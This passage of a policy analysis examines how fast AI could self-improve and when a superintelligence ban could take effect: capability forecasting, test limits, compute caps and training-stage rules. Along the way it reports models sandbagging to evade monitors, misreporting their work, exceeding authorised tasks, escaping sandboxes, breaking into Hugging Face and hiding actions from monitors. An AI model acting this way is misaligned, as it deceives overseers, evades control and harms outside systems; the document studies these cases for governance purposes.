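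A minimum doubling time would lengthen these estimates considerably. If no doubling could take less than one month, ten doublings at r = 2 would take 14 months instead of 10. If none could take less than two months, ten doublings would take 21 months at r = 2 and 22 months at r = 1.2. With such a minimum, the length of a training run would matter more than the value of r, which economists disagree about.

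In their summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers could shorten training runs and experiments step by step, because better algorithms have historically made both more efficient. Some improvements, such as better tools around a finished model, require no new main training run. This seems a good reason to expect the time between model generations to fall, but not to only a few days.

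Tasks that only people can do would also slow the loop. If people must do 10% of the work on each new model, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a human share that shrinks as AI improves. One parameter sets how much advances in technology increase the amount of AI research per chip, and another sets how much they reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do.

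The second parameter can be decisive. If the human share halves with each doubling of technology, ten doublings reduce it from 10% to about 0.01%, and people hardly delay the research. If it falls by only 13% with each doubling, it is still 2.5% after ten, and research can then go at most 40 times as fast as it would with people alone. This example assumes that the human tasks can't be skipped or replaced, which is the strictest case. Nobody has good data on how the share changes in practice, and a company might drop some human checks if they became the only thing slowing it down.

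A system could also become superhuman at AI research without becoming a superintelligence. Progress in programming and mathematics can be quick because a computer can check the results. A drug, a military strategy or a negotiating position has to be tested in the real world, which may take months or years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider an acceleration in narrow, easily checked skills more likely in the near term than a broad one. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the inference that automated AI research would lead to a superintelligence that excels in every domain.

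If they are right, the window might be long under a definition of superintelligence that requires outperforming humans at "essentially all cognitive tasks". But a system that was superhuman only at programming and AI research could do serious harm during that window.

Even if the software feedback stopped, progress might not return to its old pace. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes further feedback loops in which AI improves chip technology and expands chip production. These loops depend on factories, power stations and investment, so they would probably take years rather than months. Governments could also observe them far more easily than a change in a company's code.

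### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most direct measurement of AI's part in AI research and development comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

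The two findings are compatible, because rapid growth in the index does not imply equally rapid growth in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% went as slowly as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. This calculation leaves out AI's help with projects that people lead, so the real effect may be larger.

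More recent evidence points to a faster pace. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reported in November that Anthropic had acknowledged that its progress could now be twice as fast as in 2024–2025. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR studied Anthropic's records, concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check METR's result because it relies on non-public data and on Anthropic's internal index instead of Epoch's.

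A faster pace is not yet an explosion, because AI could double the speed of research once and leave it there. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Their condition is

*return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.*

The first factor, r, is about 1. The last is 6.5, counting a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency as one unit of algorithmic progress. The middle factor must therefore be at least 0.15, so a model one point higher on Epoch's index would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive. One point is, for example, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8.

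Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current value from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that the earlier model had given no clear benefit. Surveyed Anthropic engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is a little over half of what the condition requires.

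The figure of four is very likely too high, as the paper itself says. In a METR survey it cites, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains come to only 2% to 4% a point, so the feedback would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, puts the corresponding figure at roughly five to ten times in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

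An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also note that overall research gains tend to be smaller than gains in the tasks people do with AI, because labour is only one input to research.

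Since September, according to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responds that AI research resembles mathematics, where within a few years models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems through persistence. If he is right, the gain per index point could rise suddenly, and an average over the past two years would be a poor guide to future gains.

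Forecasts made before this evidence were cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about when AI might become able to do this, and gives little indication of how quickly it would improve afterward.

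### How much time each window would leave

To apply the timing condition to these windows, suppose that a ban takes effect when AI reaches human level, authorities again need nine months to respond, and the point of no return comes at the tenth doubling.

| r | Window | Doublings completed after nine months | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 months | 6 | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 19 months | 3 | 10 months |
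| 1 | 30 months | 3 | 21 months |
| 0.7 | 13 years | 2 | More than 12 years |

At r = 2 the ban would succeed, but a lawsuit that delayed enforcement by five weeks would make it fail, because the last four doublings take only one month. The one-year window in *AI 2027* and in Davidson's model would leave about three months. In Bostrom's fast takeoff, no plausible improvement in reporting or enforcement would help, and a ban could work only if it applied before AI reached human level.

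If the window lasted several years, a ban on human-level AI would be practical even with slow courts and difficult negotiations. Legislators who had banned only superintelligence would also have time to replace that law with a stricter one after human-level AI arrived. In a ten-month window, they could do this only if they had drafted the stricter law beforehand.

Authorities might not know until late which case they were in. After five months, software would have improved by about nine index points at r = 2 and seven at r = 0.7. This two-point difference is smaller than the error in Epoch's score for a single model, yet authorities would have five months left at r = 2 and about 13 years at r = 0.7.

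## Learning what a model can do only after it has been trained

Authorities may learn late how far AI has come because developers do too. A developer can usually forecast how well its next model will predict text on average, but it generally has to build the model to find out whether it can break into a well-defended computer. If a capability triggers the ban, a forbidden system may therefore exist for some time before even its developer knows it has that capability.

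### Average error and particular abilities

During the main training run, engineers track the model's average error in predicting text, known as the loss. Loss falls smoothly as models and their training data grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard formula:

*loss = floor + A / (model size)^a + B / (amount of data)^b.*

The floor is the error that remains however large the model becomes. Researchers estimate the other constants from cheap training runs, then calculate the loss of a much more expensive model. But Lourie and colleagues got an accurate curve only after trying 256 combinations of training settings at each model size. With four combinations, they saw no pattern. Their largest model had 268 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by commercial standards. They warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate.

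Predicting a particular ability from loss is much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, got worse as loss improved, fluctuated or followed no trend. The paper also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and found that three followed a different trend in each, apparently because of details such as the number of answer choices.

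Multiple-choice questions illustrate the difference. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most tempting wrong answer 25%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 40% and the wrong one 45%. Its error on the right answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, researchers would also have to forecast the probability of every wrong answer.

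Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On one science test, the probability a model assigned to the right answer closely tracked training compute on about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when they compared that probability only with those of the wrong answers on offer, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

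Loss and ability are still connected. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. A developer could use this to judge when a second model will match the first, but a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent the first.

Some researchers therefore forecast test scores from the trend across successive models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) used a model's release date to predict how highly users would rate it, then used that predicted rating to predict its test score. On past models, the method's typical error was about ten percentage points. For RE-Bench, a test of research engineering in machine learning, the paper predicted that AI would match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval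 from August 2025 to May 2033. That range is too wide to be much help to a legislator, and research engineering is one of the skills that matter most for recursive self-improvement. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

### How a test can miss an ability

Staff can test a model once it has been trained. A high score shows that the model has the ability being tested, unless it cheated, but a low score may only show that the testers did not know how to elicit the ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore states that tests for dangerous capabilities can measure when a model reaches a threshold only if elicitation is sufficient.

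Simple tests can greatly understate what a model can do. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few basic tools, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. The researchers forecast that models with strong elicitation would reach 90% around March 2026 and that models with their simple tools would need until January 2028. If those forecasts were right, an inspector who used only the simple tools would learn almost two years late that models could reach 90%.

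For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the same comparison gave a delay of only six months. Pimpale and colleagues suspect this is because few people had yet tried hard to elicit the ability. A small gap between ordinary and expert testing is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do better.

The model can also improve after the test. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues argued that developers could significantly improve AI capabilities without expensive retraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides newer measurements from about 7,000 versions of models. For each amount of training compute, it estimates the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. Models that had completed only the main training run were already close to that score on tests of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and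 on following instructions. A regulator who tested a model between the main run and post-training would get a fair idea of what it knew but badly underestimate how well it might soon reason.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether these estimates held for later models. On four of the six tests, the estimates held to within two percentage points. In mathematics, the score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising, so a compute limit chosen to keep mathematical ability at a certain level would have become too high.

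Finally, a test involves far fewer requests than public use. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, 10,000 test requests have only a 1% chance of revealing it, while a service that handles a billion requests would produce about a thousand such answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Their method could warn a developer before release, but it also needs a trained model.

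### Models that recognise tests

A test result is also harder to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but testers can no longer assume that it will.

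Testers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this is less dependable for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could do badly on tests on purpose without being caught. These findings come largely from experiments in which staff told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra respected safety restrictions more reliably than Sol.

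So there is no evidence here that Astra hid an ability of its own accord. But a ban triggered by test scores would give developers a motive to make their models underperform, and inspectors could not rely on a model's reasoning to detect this.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Britain's AI Security Institute ran Astra in simulated computer networks without OpenAI's usual safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed a forbidden attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The institute noted that Astra might have been influenced by knowing the network was simulated. That possibility matters more for predicting what Astra would do in a real network than for a trigger based on ability, because a model that can carry out the attack in a realistic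 simulation has much of the skill whether or not it knows the network is simulated.

### The GPT-6 Astra timeline

Astra is a well-documented example of a developer gradually discovering that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected system when given only a general goal. Once a model reaches this level, the policy requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

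Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own announcements, beginning with *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) adds an earlier date, when Astra's mathematical results were published.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | OpenAI publishes Astra's solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems |
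| 6 August | After several days of test results, OpenAI concludes that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces this and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI says its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large run that it had paused |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
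| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra |

The designation came thirty days after the mathematical results. Astra must have existed before 2 August, so the full delay was probably longer, though it is unclear from the dates when Astra first had the cybersecurity skills.

OpenAI had reasons to take its time assessing Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but might have seen those flaws during training. Staff therefore built a second test from more recently disclosed flaws, and experts tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

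Suppose the line had been superintelligence and a law had banned any system beyond it. Even acting in good faith, OpenAI would have had a prohibited system for at least a month without having established that it was prohibited. In the fastest case in the previous section, with r at 2, the last four of the ten doublings could happen during a delay of this length, before anyone outside the company had made a decision.

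The case also suggests a remedy. OpenAI restricted work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, 25 days before it was convinced that Astra had reached it. The company applies the same principle to alarms from its monitoring software. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. A ban could likewise apply to any model that its developer cannot show to be below the line. It would sometimes stop harmless models, and it would depend on the developer to run the tests and report the results honestly, but it would remove much of the delay caused by waiting for proof.

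More models soon reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported on the second one eight weeks after Astra's designation. OpenAI sells it at a tenth of Astra's price per token and suggests using it for work such as entering invoices into accounting software. On 5 November, OpenAI gave the same rating to a specialised security model for vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

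### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks testers had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

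The tests kept a flawed product off the market, but they took place after OpenAI had trained the model, and the decision not to release it did not undo that training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate what went wrong, and train for better behaviour.

The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its conduct, which a company can reasonably hope to correct with more training. A ban on superintelligence would instead apply to what a model is able to do. If tests on a finished model revealed a forbidden ability, the company could cancel the release, but the forbidden system would still be on its computers.

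An incident in July 2026 suggests that a model can be dangerous before its release, so even a few weeks in which its developer doesn't know what it can do could lead to harm. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test to find out what its models could do when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

### Tests during training

Supporters of a capability trigger can reply that nobody has to wait for a finished model. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can test each one. The longest that a new ability could then go unnoticed, if the tests are good enough to find it, is

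*longest delay = time between checkpoints + time to test one.*

With a checkpoint every two weeks and one week of testing, testers would find out that a model had crossed the line at most three weeks after it did. If training stopped during each test, the model would have trained for at most two weeks past the line by then. Eight such tests would extend a 16-week run to 24 weeks, a delay that a company in a race would not accept lightly. Testers would also have to give each checkpoint some post-training before judging it, to allow for the gap that Zhang and colleagues found in mathematics.

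In August, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence throughout training that its models behave as their developers intend. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before employees could use it outside research, and another before release. OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its procedures, and they concern the models' conduct at least as much as their abilities. They show that testing during training is practical, but are weak evidence that it would catch an unexpected ability in time.

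More direct evidence comes from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which describes a method for predicting when in a training run an ability will appear. The researchers fixed their forecasting rule in advance and tested it on ten new runs of a kind it had not been fitted to. In all ten, the ability appeared within the predicted interval. The rule also raised no false alarms in 18 runs in which the researchers had prevented the model from acquiring the ability.

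That is encouraging, but a method that works only three times out of four would still succeed in all ten runs about 6% of the time. The researchers also had to define the ability before they could forecast it, which would be hard to do for superintelligence.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that the mechanism behind an ability sometimes forms before the model shows the ability in its behaviour. Examining these mechanisms could therefore give inspectors another source of early warning. Abilities generally emerge at similar stages in different training runs, although some runs differ substantially.

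### Forecasts from smaller models

The same survey reports that in 2024, Snell and colleagues used small models to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough conversion, a fourfold increase in compute corresponds to about nine points on Epoch's index, or almost eight months of progress at the recent rate. This is slightly less than the nine-month response time in the earlier hypothetical example.

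To use this method on its next flagship model, a developer would need test models trained with at least a quarter as much compute, so the test models would be large too. It would also have to know which ability to look for. The finding that only 39% of tasks improve predictably is a further reason for caution, although Lourie, Hu and Cho think better techniques might raise that share.

### Safety margins below the line

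Legislators could also set the trigger below the level of ability that worries them, so that even a late discovery would leave time to act. OpenAI's policy has a similar level, "High", one step below Critical. The company first treated a released model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months after that, it could not rule out Critical, and about seven months after the February decision it designated Astra as Critical. If High had triggered a ban, authorities would have had roughly half a year to respond, again less than the nine months in the example.

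The warning also did not ensure that the company was ready. In August, OpenAI still had to pause work while it strengthened its security, which it said caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The break-in at Hugging Face was another reason for the security work. OpenAI had prepared further ahead for biological risks, announcing extra safeguards in June 2025 when its models were approaching the High level but none had reached it.

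The evidence on elicitation and post-training adds another term to the earlier formula for a margin:

*margin = rate of progress × response time + measurement error + later gains from the same model.*

The last term is the hardest to estimate because it depends on tools that nobody has built yet. Better software took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33% to 62% on SWE-bench Verified. A legislator who relied on the simple test to keep a model like that from ever passing 60% would have had to set the limit at about 30%, which would have banned a model that still failed two tasks out of three.

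## Rules that apply at training and rules that apply at release

Legislators can also make a trigger take effect sooner by tying it to an earlier stage of a model's development. They might require approval before a company buys a large number of chips, starts a training run, uses a model internally or sells it. At later stages, people can know more about what the model can do, but it could already have done more harm.

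| Stage | What an inspector can check | Danger already present | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Sales records, data centres, power supply | None from the future model | Building an undeclared cluster |
| Starting the main run | Number of chips, planned training compute | None until the model acquires abilities | Exceeding a compute cap |
| Post-training | Checkpoints, training tasks, records of the model's actions | Break-ins and escapes during training or tests | Continuing a run without approval |
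| Internal deployment | Company logs, if the company shares them | Automated AI research, sabotage, theft of the weights | Using a model for forbidden work |
| Public release | The service itself, which outsiders can test | Misuse by customers | Selling access to a prohibited model |
| Publication of weights | The file | Misuse and modification that nobody can stop | Uploading the file |

A ban on buying chips would apply earliest, but it would also be the least targeted of these rules, because the chips used to train models also run existing products for customers. A duty to register large clusters would be less burdensome. Authorities would know where a large training run could take place, but not what the owner was training there.

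Training itself can be dangerous. Post-training now includes long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools, and software rewards the attempts that succeed. A model that can run programs can attack other computers before anyone has decided to deploy it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and in September 2026 another OpenAI model got past a block on internet access during a training run.

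### Internal deployment

A ban that applies at release does not cover what a company does with a model before then. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), collects the few public examples of how long this period can last. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Competition may since have shortened these delays. For example, OpenAI began to release Astra about a month after publishing its mathematical results.

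The delays could lengthen again if a model became more valuable as a researcher than as a product. Stix and colleagues argue that a company able to automate its own research would pull further ahead of its rivals, and might stop selling its best models to keep competitors from using them. The company Safe Superintelligence has said from the start that its only product will be a superintelligence. A ban triggered by release would not affect the company until that product was finished and on sale.

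Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that can do AI research without supervision. A company trains such a model in January and uses it to develop a successor, which is ready in June. The successor then designs a third model, which turns out in September to be a superintelligence. The company has released none of them, so it has not broken the law.

Models in internal use may also have fewer safeguards than the versions that customers get. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and a model that helps to build its successor needs access to the company's code and chips. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no public evidence of what permissions such models received. Anthropic's later figures for Claude show that models now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors, but not how much freedom they have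 while doing it.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines four frameworks in more detail. It concludes that the European Union's AI Act probably covers most internal use, since the Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", although nobody has tested this reading. But European regulators receive a detailed report on a model only when the company puts it on the market. Before that, they mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

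California and New York require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. Their laws also call for a review before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, but do not define the word. Kwon and Casper point out that a model may change a lot between reports as staff train it further and connect it to more tools, and that the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. Regulators cannot check the summaries independently because they do not receive the underlying test data.

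A quarter is also a long time if AI research accelerates. In the fastest case considered earlier, with r at 2, reports after three, six and nine months would together cover six of the ten doublings. The next report would be due two months after the tenth doubling.

A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a company's code, training data and weights, but they would have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper contrast this approach with the oversight of nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and drug trials, where companies submit their plans and results before and during testing. A ban on superintelligence would need similar access to AI companies, because internal use produces none of the customer complaints or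 press coverage that alert regulators to a product.

### Training compute as a trigger

A regulator can check training compute before a run begins, which is its main advantage over capability as a trigger. The amount is roughly

*training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds.*

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 of these chips, which would cost around $100 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. A company has to plan such a purchase well ahead and find a building and a power supply for the chips, so an inspector has a fair chance of learning about the run in time.

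Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Unless the developer successfully argues that the model poses no such risk, it must test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Passing the threshold triggers extra scrutiny but does not prohibit the model, so a mistake does much less harm than it would under a ban.

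Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler also recommend this use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They consider compute the best tool available for identifying models that may be risky, but insufficient for regulation on its own, and want regulators to combine it with tests of what models can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise defends thresholds mainly as an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

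Compute is only a proxy for ability because two developers can use the same amount and get very different models. One may have better data or algorithms, or may build on a model that somebody else trained. A cap has to specify whether that earlier training counts. The AI Act uses cumulative compute, and its recitals include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total, which prevents some obvious ways of avoiding the limit.

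Computation used to run a finished model does not count towards its training, but it can greatly affect what the model can do, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in this computation could derail regulation based on training-compute thresholds. Limiting the chips available to run a model would partly address this problem, but it would also restrict ordinary commercial services.

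### How quickly a fixed cap loses its effect

Better algorithms let developers get more from each operation. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap allows ten times as much effective compute after

*years = log 10 ÷ log g.*

Legislators would have to divide the cap by g every year to keep effective compute constant. The table starts from a cap of 10^25 FLOP and uses the same H100 assumptions.

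| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a fixed cap allows ten times the effective compute | Cap needed after two years (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | About 360 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 | About 90 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^22 | About 13 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1 |

The threefold rate is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Their range would put the first tenfold gain between 1.4 and 3.9 years away. A sixfold rate falls within the wider range of 2.5 to ten that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Rates of 16 and 60 are well above that range and are best treated as tests of how a cap would work if progress were much faster. They are more plausible for a developer matching an existing model than for one trying to surpass the best, because a developer that is catching up can copy methods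 that already work and train on the stronger model's answers.

Even at the lowest rate of progress, a government that kept lowering the cap would have to find clusters as small as 360 chips after two years, compared with 3,200 at the start. After ten years the cap would be about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in five days. A compute cap therefore gives the government some years in which large runs are easy to find, and how many depends on a rate of progress that nobody has measured well.

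Heim and Koessler suggest studying effective compute as a measure. A cap on effective compute would not erode in the same way, but regulators would have to measure the efficiency of each company's methods, which are trade secrets. The cap would therefore lack much of the simplicity that makes compute attractive as a measure.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people and suggested basing them on another measure, perplexity, alongside other tests, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and engineers calculate it directly from the loss. They can forecast loss from smaller runs, so a limit on perplexity could apply before a large run starts. It would also take account of better algorithms as well as more chips.

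A limit on perplexity also has weaknesses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published values on its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The limit would also do little to restrict post-training, where developers now add much of a model's ability to reason.

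### Stopping a run after it has begun

If a model shows an alarming ability halfway through training, a rule at the training stage helps only if the developer can stop. Stopping is technically simple because the developer can save a checkpoint and continue from it later. OpenAI stopped twice, in the summer and autumn of 2026.

The first halt came immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI suspended frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models become more capable, not simply a reaction to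 the break-in. The new safeguards include ongoing monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as running the model.

In the second halt, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models after a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet on 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it restarted training.

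Anthropic acted at an earlier stage, delaying the main training run of new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents.

These cases suggest that enforcement can be very quick when a company cooperates. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. Almost all the response time would then be spent finding the problem and deciding to act. Finding it is still difficult. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

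The pauses were also short and voluntary. At the recent industry-wide rate of 14 index points a year, rivals would have gained about 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 points in six weeks. A prohibition lasting several years would set a company back far more, and would test whether a government could keep the chips idle after the company wanted to restart. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

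### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to justify any frontier reinforcement learning run with structured safety documentation before continuing it. The company hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a full safety case.

Under the procedure 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, one team argues that a training run is safe, and someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for gaps in the argument. Senior leaders then review both, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not answer a high-priority alarm within a set time, training stops automatically. A newly discovered security flaw that undermines the safety argument would also trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

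Under such a law, a violation would be easy to define. A company would break the law by continuing a training run without an approved safety case, whether or not the resulting model turned out to be dangerous. Authorities could compare the company's approvals with its records of training runs, and would not have to prove that a system was superintelligent. They would still need a way to find unrecorded runs.

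It is harder to say what would make a safety case convincing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) focus on arguments for deploying a system in a given context, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. Before training, the system does not exist, so its developer has to argue from forecasts and the strength of its containment. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

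OpenAI's proposal also leaves the final decision to its own executives. The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI has separate reviews for those stages, and for Astra it made staff check that the model behaved as intended before broader internal deployment. But a company that reviews its own safety cases has a financial interest in approving them, so a ban would need an outside body with the power to refuse approval.

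### The case for waiting until release

Rules at release interfere with far less research than rules at training, because most experiments never become products and a company can learn from a failed model without asking permission. Kwon and Casper criticize the gaps in existing laws, but they accept that an unclear line between research and internal use could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

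A regulator at the release stage can also test a finished model instead of guessing what it will be able to do. Because loss is only weakly linked to particular abilities, a rule that applies before training will stop some harmless models and let some dangerous ones through. Later tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers. For harms that depend on large numbers of users, such as fraud or help with weapons, a rule that applies at release may be early enough.

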